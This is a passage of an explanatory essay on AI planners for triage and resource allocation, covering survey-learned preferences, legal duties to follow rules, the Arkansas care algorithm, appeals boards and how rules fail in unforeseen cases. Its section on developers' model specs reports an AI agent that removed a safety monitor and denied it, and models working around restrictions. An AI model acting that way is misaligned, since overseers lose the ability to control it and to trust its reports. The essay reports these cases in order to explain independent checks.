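where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 84%. The third step saves time, because a car with failing brakes cannot consult 1.3 million separate models. The researchers also proved that, within their model, the common voting rules would all accept the outcome with the highest average score. Nobody has to choose between those rules.

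Averaging can still reverse a vote. Suppose three voters' weights for sparing the younger of two people are −1, −1 and 3. Two of them usually spare the older person, who gets 56% of the vote across the three models. But the average weight is one third, so the car spares the younger person. Such reversals seem rare. In tests with two outcomes, the averaged model's choice matched the result of a simulated vote of the individual models 98.2% of the time.

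That figure measures agreement between models. The researchers had only about 14 answers per person and could not check how the actual visitors would have voted. In a simpler simulation with ten features, accuracy in identifying the right winner was 84.3% with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% with 100.

Noothigattu and colleagues would hold the vote only when there is no technical solution and the law does not settle what the car should do. Whether this defers to the law depends on what the programmer takes the law to forbid. German law does not specify whether the car should hit the child or the 80-year-old. A programmer who treated the law as a list of forbidden outcomes would find neither outcome on it and leave the choice to the vote, where age would decide it. But the law forbids choosing by age, whichever person the car hits, so the programmer would have to remove age from the model before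 holding the vote.

### Why an accurate survey is not a mandate

An opinion poll can predict an election's result perfectly, but only the election puts anyone in office. Voters know that they are choosing a government, everyone entitled to vote can do so, and they can reverse the choice next time. None of this was true for visitors to the Moral Machine. Its creators built it to study how people make moral decisions, and nobody asked visitors whether their answers should control real cars. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that their own work began when they realised the same answers could be used to automate those decisions.

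People may also answer a different question from the one a planner has to decide. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish what people want for themselves from what they think is right once everyone's interests count. Most users might say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, yet not believe a company should be free to offer one. Oregon confused the two when it asked people to rate symptoms they imagined having, then used those ratings to rank other people's treatments.

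An accurate survey is still useful to officials, who can learn from it which of their decisions most need defending, even if they do not change the rules. Awad and colleagues do not think that policymakers must follow the public on age. But they argue that officials who refuse to give children special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child.

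### Discriminatory preferences

Visitors to the Moral Machine also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though these preferences were weaker. The preference for high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Supporters of automated voting argue that combining many people's views cancels out individual moral mistakes. This can work for random mistakes, but not for a prejudice that most respondents share.

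Few developers would want to sell a car that favors executives, so they would filter out some preferences. Defenders of learned preferences can argue that this respects the public, because people would disown such choices on reflection. That may be true, but the survey recorded only people's choices, not what they would think on reflection, so somebody has to decide which answers to discard.

Developers could use another survey to decide which attributes to exclude, as Freedman and colleagues did when they left race out of their kidney patient profiles. But their respondents wanted age to count, so a filter based on majority opinion can keep an attribute that German law excludes. Such a filter protects people from prejudices that the majority already rejects, but they have more to fear from prejudices that the majority shares.

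Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss stronger protections. Developers could collect judgments mainly from the people a harm affects most, who also tend to know more about it. Or they could give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly, which would amount to a veto. Older people could then block a preference for the young. Someone would still have to decide who gets the veto, since parents of young children could claim to be the people most affected.

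Every filter is therefore a rule. "Ignore social status" has the same form as Rule 9, and its author needs the same kind of authority. A strict filter also leaves voters little to decide. The Moral Machine has 18 types of human character and two types of animal. Once a developer removes personal features, the 18 human types become one, and the model can use only the number of people and animals in danger, who is inside the car and who is crossing legally. Rule 9 restricts even part of that, because it forbids people who create the risk from sacrificing people who have no part in it.

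### The case against the rule-makers

Critics of deference can argue that the German commission was not very democratic. A minister chose all its members, who included a Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research and development. Outside experts addressed it at one meeting, including a managing director of the car industry's association, the VDA. When the ministry drafted the autonomous driving law in January 2021, the association responded within days (VDA, 2021), while an older pedestrian who might be hit by one of these cars probably didn't know there was a draft.

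Rule 9 does not look like the work of a body captured by industry, though, since carmakers might well prefer to sell cars that put their passengers first. Legislation also makes the rule binding, and German voters can replace their legislators. A survey also gives power to unelected people. A handful of researchers, whom voters cannot remove, chose the Moral Machine's nine factors, its characters and its two buttons.

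Official rules can also be slow. In August 2017 the German government adopted a plan to implement the commission's rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, but the binding ban came about four years after the report. A survey takes weeks, but its answers are fixed once collected. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes this as a general problem with models trained on preferences, which keep optimising for a static snapshot while users and the world change. A developer can run a new survey, but has no duty to do so. Fast official changes can be risky too, as when the US organ network changed its lung score in 2026 before inviting public comment.

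The critics have a stronger argument about whom each method reaches. Consultations favour organisations with staff to write responses. A short survey can reach a night-shift worker or a patient too ill to attend a hearing, and the Moral Machine, an online survey, reached more people than any hearing could hold. It missed people who are offline, but a properly drawn random sample, with interviews in person where necessary, could include them. Institutions that set priorities should commission such surveys much more often. The wider reach of surveys is a stronger reason to give the results to the people who write the rules, who can then be asked to explain why they ignored them, than to build the results directly into a planner.

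A rule may also stay in force after it loses public support. If most Germans wanted cars to spare children and parliament ignored them for decades, parliament's claim to represent them would weaken. However, some rules, such as a ban on choosing by age, exist to protect people whom a majority would sacrifice. The ban's unpopularity would not show that it was wrong. It would not justify a developer in overriding the ban either, because the developer would then choose the survey, its date and how unpopular a rule must be before the planner drops it.

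The drawback of this reply is that people keep losing out under a bad rule while others argue about changing it, as cancer patients did under the first version of the UK liver score. The democratic argument is least convincing for an error like that one, which no official had chosen and nobody defended. It is much stronger for Rule 9, where people disagree about values.

### Norms for a role, and who writes them

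Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow role-based standards negotiated by the people affected. People are also judged by their roles, so a parent may save their own child first, but a triage officer who does so has abused the job. On this account, answers to the Moral Machine are evidence of what people expect from a good driver, while the German act records what one society has agreed to accept from a self-driving vehicle.

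Under their demanding test, developers or institutions should be able to justify such standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The two sides disagree about whether an 80-year-old could reasonably reject a rule of sparing the young. Persad and colleagues, who give young people priority because they have had less life, would presumably say no, while the German commission would say yes. The test defines what kind of reason each side must offer, but an institution still has to decide between them.

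Where people have not agreed on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let AI systems follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on. This could work for minor details that an agreement left out. But it has the same problem as surveys when used to decide who comes first, because a model that predicts what people would agree to has no more authority than one that predicts what they would choose.

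Actual public input can come closer to authorisation when it produces principles that people can read and argue about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to collective constitutional AI, which trains a language model on written principles drawn from the public. A citizens' assembly could do something similar for a hospital or housing authority. Its members, chosen by lot, would hear evidence, question people a proposed rule would put last, and recommend a rule with reasons. The Moral Machine, by contrast, recorded clicks from a self-selected sample, without reasons. The assembly's recommendation would take effect only if the authority adopted it, but the authority could be required to explain a refusal.

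412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, has tried a smaller version with learned preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues describe how a few dozen of its donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and employees compared possible destinations for donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. These voters knew the work, and the charity, which controlled the deliveries, was a partner in the project. But on the recipients' side, only representatives of organisations such as food pantries voted, so the people who would eat the food had no direct vote. A hospital using this design could include patients from the start, then publish the weights and have its board vote on them before any planner used them.

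## Who answers when an AI departs from the rule

A hospital's AI planner can put patients in a different order from the one set by the weights its board approved and published. The supplier may have installed an old version, a learned model may have shifted the ranking, or someone may have changed the list by hand. A patient who loses a place this way needs to know whether the law allowed the change and who is responsible for it.

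### When the law allows a departure

In the United States, a federal agency must obey its own binding rules. Lawyers call this the Accardi principle, after a 1954 Supreme Court case. Joseph Accardi had asked an immigration board to stop his deportation. The attorney general's own regulations required the board to use its own judgment, but the attorney general had already sent its members a list of "unsavory characters" to deport, and Accardi was on it. The Supreme Court ordered a new hearing because the attorney general could not dictate the board's decision while those regulations remained in force, as a later appeals court explains in *Chevron Oil Co. v. Andrus* (vLex).

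A federal agency cannot justify breaking its own rule by showing that it has found a better one. According to the US Department of Justice's *Agency Rules as Constraints on the Exercise of an Agency’s Statutory Discretion* (1983), an agency must follow a rule until it amends or revokes it, even if Congress has since given the agency more discretion. A federal planner therefore could not switch from one patient to another because survey respondents favoured the second, or because a newer model predicted more survivors, unless the agency changed the rule first. The agency could also write exceptions into the rule or, unless a statute or due process requires a general rule, decide case by case without one.

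Courts disagree about which rules are binding. In OpenJurist's *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration*, an appeals court held that an agency's duty to follow its own rules extends beyond formal regulations, because the duty comes from fair play and an abhorrence of unjust discrimination. *The Accardi Principle* (Merrill, 2006) ties the duty more closely to regulations with the force of law. Gray (2014) reports that two federal appeals courts refused to enforce an internal Social Security Administration manual, while a third would send a case back if a breach had harmed the claimant. If an agency's software ranked someone contrary to an internal manual, that person could therefore have won in Texas and lost in California. The principle covers only government agencies, so a private hospital that ignored its own triage protocol would answer under other laws, such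 as those on negligence or discrimination.

In UK law, by contrast, a public body with discretion must not "fetter" it by applying a policy so rigidly that it ignores the individual case. The leading case, British Oxygen, concerned a minister who refused grants for any item costing less than £25. According to Judiciary NI (2025), the company had spent over £4 million in three years on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords ruled against the company, accepting that a ministry with many similar applications could have a policy precise enough to call a rule, provided it would listen to anyone with something new to say.

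Capsticks' *Discretion restated* reports that the Court of Appeal has since applied the same principle to immigration. Decision-makers must be willing to consider any factor, and a policy of considering only applications on a particular form would itself be too rigid. An automated planner usually works like such a form. If it has fields only for age, urgency and waiting time, it cannot take account of a letter about anything else. Somebody has to read the letter and have the power to change the order, though they may still decide against it. A language model could read the letter, but that would not help the public body legally if it had told the model to follow the score regardless. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, accepts that AI could make countless public-sector tasks better, faster and cheaper. Hearing exceptions will reduce that saving.

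UK public bodies can't freely depart from their policies either. The UK Supreme Court explained in a 2021 judgment that a policy can give people a legitimate expectation that a public body will follow it. If it does, the body must show that departing from the policy is a proportionate way to serve a competing public interest.

| Situation | US agency with a binding rule | UK public body with a policy |
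|---|---|---|
| A patient raises something the rule leaves out | It follows the rule, unless the rule contains an exception | It must consider the point, and may still follow the policy |
| A learned model disagrees with the rule | It follows the rule | It needs a justification to depart |
| Staff think the rule is out of date | It follows the rule until it changes it | It can change the policy, or justify an exception |

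The US principle thus makes the rule a binding constraint, while UK law treats it as something closer to a default with exceptions. Software can meet both standards if the rule lists its exceptions and includes a general one that lets a named official decide unusual cases. The UK liver score left less room for exceptions. If Sarah Meredith was right that it allowed neither overrides nor appeals, a patient would have had an arguable complaint that the service had fettered its discretion.

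Accardi's case is also relevant when people approve a ranking. His board still held a vote, but its members already knew which answer their superior wanted. If a rule requires officials to use their own judgment, but their agency disciplines those who disagree with its software, their signatures do not show that they used their own judgment.

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

The Arkansas Department of Human Services runs ARChoices, a Medicaid programme that pays for help with tasks such as dressing and bathing. According to Midpage (2017), for about 17 years nurses had used their discretion to set each person's weekly hours of help, commonly up to 56. In January 2016 the department replaced that discretion with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people into tiers with fixed numbers of hours. Federal Medicaid officials had approved the new programme on the understanding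 that it would use an objective tool, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*.

Recipients who sued said the change had cut their hours of care by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes a cut of that size for Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy. Her care fell from 56 hours a week to about 32, and her assessor could not tell her why.

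People had little chance to object beforehand, because the public notice of the new rules allegedly never mentioned the algorithm. They also could not find its errors afterwards. Lecher reports that the lawsuit uncovered that the software supplier had used a version that did not account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. Dobbs could not have found either error by checking the answers on her own form.

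Seven recipients sued in January 2017, and later that year the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order in their favour. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice. He barred it from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule, Arkansas Online's *Judge* (2018) reports. Nine days later he held the department in contempt for violating that order, according to Davis's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*.

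The ruling was about procedure. Griffen did not find that a state may never use an algorithm to set people's hours, or that this one was too inaccurate to use. The department could keep its formula if it adopted it properly, so it took an emergency rule to the legislature. In April 2019 the state's supreme court overturned the contempt order. Justice Kemp dissented, writing that the department "appears to have circumvented" Griffen's ruling, according to Arkansas Online's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*. Even so, the litigation forced the department to defend in public a formula it had introduced almost unnoticed.

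The department also had no approved method to fall back on when a state court barred its new one. Arkansas Online's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that federal officials refused to let the department return to nurses' discretion, which they considered too subjective. About 8,800 people still needed care. An institution that adopts an automated planner should have a backup method approved before it switches.

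A later case shows why the timing of an appeal matters. KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues* concerns another assessment tool that the department used in 2019. A recipient named Elder learned on 15 March that the department would remove her from ARChoices. It did so on 25 March, the day it received her appeal. She and the other plaintiffs argue that federal rules required the department to continue their benefits until it had decided their appeals. If Elder won, the department could restore her care. But a patient who wins an appeal over a kidney can't get it once it has been transplanted into someone else, so a useful challenge has to come before surgery or concern the next offer.

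### EU law on automated decisions

Arkansas law protected people against a rule that the state had not properly announced. EU law also protects people against decisions that software makes alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example, when a national law authorises the decision and includes safeguards. The conditions for these exceptions are stricter when the decision uses health data, as medical rankings nearly always do.

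An institution might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a bank had then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA could say the decision was not its own.

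The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores households for a city. If caseworkers house whoever is at the top of the company's list in 990 of 1,000 cases, the company might count as the decision-maker, even though the caseworkers sign the decisions. But the court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement does not prove that nobody checked the rankings, because the rankings may have been good. The city could test whether caseworkers are checking by including some deliberately wrong rankings in a training exercise and counting how many they catch.

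In a 2025 case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court considered what explanation people can demand. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell the person how much different data about them would have changed the result. The web calculator for the UK liver score gives people this kind of explanation.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The high-risk list, Annex III, includes software that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, and software that triages emergency patients. It also covers systems public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, which would probably include a tool like the one in Arkansas. A ventilator planner would fit the triage entry, but an organ match run fits it less clearly, since most patients on a waiting list are not emergencies.

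None of the Act's high-risk duties apply to these systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments postponed them. The amendments came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives 2028 for some other high-risk systems. For now, a patient in the EU who objects to an automated triage decision has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

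### Developer, institution and official

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the institution that uses it. The provider must manage risks, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. These duties do not settle who is to blame for a particular wrong ranking, but one reasonable approach is to ask who could have prevented it.

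| What went wrong | Who mainly answers | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The software misapplies the published rule | The developer, and the institution if it never tested the software | Working out some test cases by hand |
| The software runs an old version of the rule | Whoever had the job of updating it | The version number in the record |
| The institution asked for weights other than the published ones | The institution | Its instructions to the developer |
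| An official changes the order without permitted grounds | The official, and the institution if it failed to supervise them | The two orders and the stated reason |
| An official approves an error they had no real chance to spot | The institution | Workload and what the screen displayed |

The institution appears in most of the rows because it chose the system and has authority over the resource. It should also answer to the patient first, whoever made the mistake, because patients have no contract with the developer and usually cannot tell a software fault from a policy. The hospital can investigate and then pursue its supplier. Stanford's own people designed its vaccine formula, so it had less room to blame anyone else.

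The last row is the easiest for an institution to overlook. An official who must approve 400 rankings in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Naming an approver is fair only if that person has the time, information and power to say no.

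### What a departure record contains

These people can't properly answer for the decision unless someone can reconstruct what happened. Here is a usable record, with invented details, of the case where the caseworker passed over a wheelchair user when the only free flat was upstairs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule version | Housing priority rule 4.2, in force since 1 March |
| Recommended order | Household 118, then household 204 |
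| Actual order | Household 204, then household 118 |
| Reason | Ground 3, unsuitable home: two flights of stairs, and the applicant in 118 uses a wheelchair |
| Approver | The housing manager, by name, at 10:40 a.m. on 6 May |
| Notice | Letter to 118 the same day with the reason and how to appeal; 118 keeps first place for the next accessible home |

The version of the rule matters because a ranking that is correct under one version can look wrong under another. After the US lung weights changed in May 2026, for example, a reviewer still using the old weights could wrongly accuse staff of skipping a patient. The record should also preserve the data the planner had at the time, so that a reviewer can run the rule again.

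The reason for departing from the rule has to be something another person can check. "The model gave 204 a higher score" isn't enough, because it only repeats that the planner preferred 204. A list of permitted reasons makes them easier to count, but staff also need space to give the facts. A vague category can hide the actual reason, as "Other" did when patients waiting for organs were skipped.

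Software should open a record automatically whenever the actual order differs from the recommended one. If it finds 40 differences in a month and staff have explained only 25, the institution knows that 15 explanations are missing. If the institution relied on staff to report their own exceptions, it would know about only the 25.

Institutions will probably want to leave out notice more than any other field, because it invites complaints. But someone who doesn't know they lost a place cannot challenge the decision, however good the rest of the record is. The letter can explain the departure without identifying the other household or disclosing anyone else's health information. In an evacuation, staff could record a spoken reason and send the notice afterwards.

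### What developers tell their models to do

If the planner is a language model, its behaviour also depends on what the company that trained it taught it to do when a rule looks wrong. OpenAI sets this out in its Model Spec, revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Developers here are those who build applications on the model, such as a hospital that made its own triage tool.

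*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and discusses the new text. OpenAI wants the model to warn people about a bad decision and flag its disagreement, but not to substitute its own judgment or get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. Given the first version of the UK liver score, a model that behaved this way would have ranked cancer patients as the formula required and told the transplant service that the results made no sense.

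The patient is not part of this chain of command. A published rule would normally reach the model through the hospital's instructions, and the hospital could tell it to use a different priority order. Mowshowitz says the Spec's highest level, which users and developers cannot override, now puts more emphasis on not violating applicable laws. That could block some instructions, but a model would struggle to tell whether an internal manual is legally binding when US appeals courts have disagreed on that question. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance for hard cases.

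Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. The 37-page draft should guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

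Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on character and judgment than OpenAI's Spec does. But it tells Claude to express disagreement openly, by raising concerns, proposing alternatives, asking for further authorisation or declining to take part as a conscientious objector. Claude may not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it.

All three companies therefore want a model to object openly instead of quietly changing the order. Refusal causes a problem in triage that it doesn't cause in most office work, because patients still need someone to rank them. A hospital whose planner might refuse needs staff who can apply the official rule by hand.

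Models do not always behave as these documents require. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. A hospital should therefore not let the planner write the only record of its own departures from the rule. Separate software that the planner cannot edit can calculate the official order and compare it with what happened.

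## Cases the rule did not foresee

A departure record works best when the rule lists the permitted reasons for an exception, but the list can include only reasons that its writers foresaw. *Incorporating COVID-19 Related Organ Failure In Candidate Listings* (Miller, 2020) describes how lung transplants emerged in 2020 as a treatment for some Covid-19 patients. The US waiting list had no diagnosis code for these patients. Public comment on new codes opened on 31 August (OPTN, 2020), and hospitals could use them from 28 October, according to UNOS's *COVID-19 organ failure diagnosis codes for heart and lung candidate listings* (2020). Although this was quick for a national rule, 58 days is a long wait for a patient whose lungs have failed.

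### Why written rules run out

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why rules keep leaving cases unsettled in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. The ban clearly covers cars, but its words do not settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this open texture. A general term clearly applies to some cases, but somebody has to decide whether it applies to others.

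More careful drafting cannot remove open texture, because rule-makers do not know every combination of facts that will arise and have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. The town, for example, never decided how much quiet it would give up for children with toy cars. Fixing the meaning of every word would settle such questions in advance, but Hart thought it would settle them "in the dark".

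Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected that even the clear cases are less clear than they look. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his counterexample: a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but Fuller thought nobody could know whether the ban applied without asking what the ban was for.

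A new disease can resemble Fuller's truck more than Hart's toy car. If a triage rule ranks patients by a severity score, staff can calculate the score for someone with the new disease as easily as for anyone else. The rule's wording is clear, but the rule fails because the score no longer measures what it was meant to measure. A planner that asks for help only when the wording is unclear would therefore miss the case.

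Institutions can leave some questions open on purpose. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares rules, whose content is decided in advance, with standards such as "drive with reasonable care", whose content is decided when somebody applies them. Rules usually cost more to create but less to apply. Suppose a health service would spend £60,000 writing a rule for a rare liver condition and £100 applying it to each patient, while having a panel of doctors decide each case would cost £1,600 per patient. The rule saves £1,500 per patient, so it pays for itself after 40 patients. That takes four years if the condition comes up ten times a year, and 20 years if it comes up twice a year.

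The comparison involves compliance as well as cost, because people can follow a rule more reliably when they can learn its requirements cheaply before they act. Kaplow also separates when a decision is made from how detailed it is. A rule written in advance can be crude, and a panel deciding later can also use a very simple test.

### Why learned preferences run out too

Hart compared teaching by words with teaching by example. A father can tell his son that every man must take off his hat in church, or he can take off his own hat and say that this is how to behave. A boy taught by example has to guess whether it matters which hand his father used. A model trained on people's choices has the same difficulty, because the choices come without the reasons for them.

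A learned model's guess may work well until the model is used on cases that differ from its training data, a change called distribution shift. Suppose people answered a survey about patients with ordinary pneumonia, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their answers multiplies a patient's priority by 0.75 for each extra point on a severity score. A patient who scores 4 then has about 18 times the priority of one who scores 14, and the model predicts that 95% of people would put the first patient ahead.

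Now both patients have a new disease, and the severity score doesn't predict who survives it. People who knew this might split evenly, but the model still predicts 95%. That number measures the gap between two scores, not how many similar cases were in the training data, which may have had none.

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin and colleagues (2022) tested models on this kind of unfamiliar case, using 148 short stories in which someone has a reason to break a rule, such as a rule against jumping a queue. They propose that people consider the rule's purpose, whether breaking it this time would defeat that purpose, and how much is at stake for everyone involved. For instance, a person who is about to be sick can go to the front of a bathroom queue because the others lose only a minute, and making that person wait would be much worse.

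Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, did about as well as chance at predicting people's answers to questions about exceptions to rules. It did worse than random guessing on cross-entropy because it was confident in some of its wrong answers. Cross-entropy is the average, across questions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. A model that always assigns 50% to each of two answers scores 0.69, while one that assigns 95% to its chosen answer but is right only half the time scores 1.52.

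Jin and colleagues got better predictions by prompting a language model to work through the considerations that people use. Today's models reason far better than any of these, but it is still doubtful whether they can tell when a case is hard. For example, the models that Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned on choices about who should get a kidney were poor at predicting when people would choose to flip a coin. Even if a model could predict permissible exceptions perfectly, someone would still have to authorize it to make them.

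### Appeals panels and review boards

Institutions mostly deal with unforeseen cases by asking a group of experts. In the UK, the National Appeals Panel considers liver patients who do not meet the standard criteria for joining the waiting list. Seven transplant centres have one vote each, but the centre that brings the appeal cannot vote, and approval takes four votes. The panel decides ordinary appeals within five working days and asks for answers within 12 hours when a patient may die within days.

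Between 2011 and 2020, the panel received 149 appeals and approved 128 of them, including all ten for children. It approved 52 of the 56 super-urgent adult appeals and 66 of the 83 other adult appeals. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant. Ten of the remaining 23 came off the list because their condition had worsened.

Among the adults who received transplants, 98% survived one year and 90% survived five, compared with about 95% and 83% of standard elective patients nationally. These results are reassuring for the patients the panel accepted, but their median age was only 39, and nobody compared them with similar patients who met the normal criteria. The results also can't show whether the panel was right to refuse 19 adults, 12 of whom had cancer, because none of them received a transplant through the appeal.

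Approval puts a patient on the list but does not raise their position on it, so the panel could not have helped Sarah Meredith, whose complaint was about her score.

The US Lung Review Board can change patients' scores. Under OPTN's *Revise Lung Review Board Guidelines, Guidance, and Policy for Continuous Distribution* (2022), 13 transplant programmes appoint members, and up to nine of them have five days to review each request for a higher score. A hospital can appeal a refusal to the board and then to the lung committee, and the time limits total 38 days. If the vote is tied, or nobody votes, the patient gets the requested score.

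This default protects a very sick patient from slow reviewers, but the extra points for that patient push others down the list, and those patients have no part in the hearing. The default can also mislead anyone who trains a model on the board's decisions, since some approvals might have happened only because nobody voted.

Exception requests can reveal a fault in the rule itself. HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* compared the first months of the 2023 lung score with the period before. Registrations with at least one exception request rose from 38 to 120, and transplants for patients with blood type O fell from 308 to 276. In July the network realised that the simulations behind the policy had not screened out incompatible blood types. The board approved a correction on 22 September that took effect five days later. OPTN (2024) reports that monthly exception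 requests then fell and levelled off. Some of the early rise may have come from hospitals adjusting to the new system, but a jump of this size is a good reason to check the formula.

Correcting the rule helps everyone with the same problem, including patients whose doctors didn't think to request an exception. Emergency powers make corrections faster. In July 2022, for example, the OPTN's executive committee created an exception for heart patients whose implanted pumps had been recalled, and HRSA reports that the board later made it permanent.

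The same powers can let a board skip public comment even when it has time for it. OPTN (2023) records that board members discussed stricter criteria for emergency changes when they approved the blood-type correction. Two years later, the OPTN resolution that changed the lung weights applied a very loose test, declaring only that emergency action was "warranted and in the best interests of the OPTN and its members".

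| | UK appeals panel | US Lung Review Board | OPTN emergency change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Whether one patient can join the list | Whether one patient gets a higher score | The rule for everyone |
| Speed | 12 hours to five working days | Five days, before appeals | Five days from vote to use for blood type; over five months for the 2025 lung weights |
| Consistency | All the other centres can vote on adult cases | Reviewers vary between cases | Everyone gets the same rule |
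| If nobody answers | The chair can decide ordinary appeals after seven days | The patient gets the requested score | The old rule stays |
| Main risk of abuse | A centre overstates its own patient's prospects | The same, and weak requests can pass by default | The board avoids public comment without a real emergency |

### Four designs and one new disease

An AI planner could combine an official rule with learned values in several ways, and a new disease shows how they differ. Suppose an unknown infection fills a hospital's intensive-care unit. The official rule ranks patients by a severity score, where a lower score should mean a better chance of survival. Patients who score 0 to 7 form the top tier and go before everyone else. Within each tier, patients with lower scores go first. But this infection kills through blood clots, which the score does not measure. Three patients need the last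 ventilator, and anyone who does not get it will die.

| Patient | Age | Severity score | Tier | Real chance of surviving on the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 68 | 4 | Top | 30% |
| Tom | 45 | 6 | Top | 40% |
| Ruth | 50 | 9 | Lower | 80% |

Nobody at the hospital knows the figures in the last column. One doctor has noticed that patients with a bad result on a clotting test tend to die, and Ida and Tom both have bad results. The hospital also has a model of survey respondents' values, which strongly favours younger patients.

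The hospital could treat the tiers as a hard limit and use learned values to decide within them. While a top-tier patient is waiting, software removes everyone in the lower tier, and the model then ranks whoever is left. The limit excludes Ruth, the patient most likely to live. Tom gets the ventilator because he is younger than Ida, a ranking based on values that people expressed about other diseases. The log shows the version of the rule, the patients removed and the model's scores. A hospital that rejects age as a reason would also have to remove it from the model.

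A hard limit needs to be in separate software, because training a model to follow a rule does not guarantee that it will. In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on written specifications and raised their average compliance scores from 0.73–0.89 to 0.80–0.93. This is a real improvement, but a limit is not hard if the planner breaks the tiers even one time in twenty.

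Learned values have less influence if they only break ties, as in the kidney-exchange design. The planner follows the official order and consults the model only when two patients have the same score. There is no tie here, so Ida gets the ventilator, and the log has to record little more than the three scores and the version of the rule. This design is the easiest to check, but it picks the patient with the worst chance. Learned values have more influence when the rule is coarser. If the hospital ranked patients by tier alone, Ida and Tom would tie, and the model would choose Tom.

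Alternatively, the planner could follow the rule by default and call an official when a novelty test finds that a case differs from the cases the rule or model was based on. A test that looks for unusual values in patients' records could easily miss this disease, because these patients may have the same ages, blood pressures and scores as people the hospital has treated for years. Only the link between the score and death has changed. Another common test is to train several models on different samples and check whether they disagree. This would probably fail too, since all the models would have learned the old link.

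Two simpler checks would work better. The first flags any patient whose diagnosis is missing from the data that researchers used to test the score. It can flag even the first patient, if someone has recognised that the disease is new. The second compares predicted deaths with actual ones. Suppose the score predicts that 10% of top-tier patients will die, and 8 of the first 20 do. If the prediction were right, the chance of at least 8 deaths would be about 1 in 2,400. This check works even if nobody has named the disease, but it needs 20 results first.

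When a check raises an alarm, the planner shows the triage officer the official priority order, the reason for the alarm and the clotting results. If she trusts the doctor's observation, she gives the ventilator to Ruth and records why. She is acting on weak evidence, and a colleague on the next shift might choose Ida instead.

Too many false alarms would also wear officers down. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases are truly new, and that the test catches 9 of them but flags 50 ordinary ones. Only 9 of the 59 alarms, or about 15%, would be real, and officers might start dismissing alarms unread.

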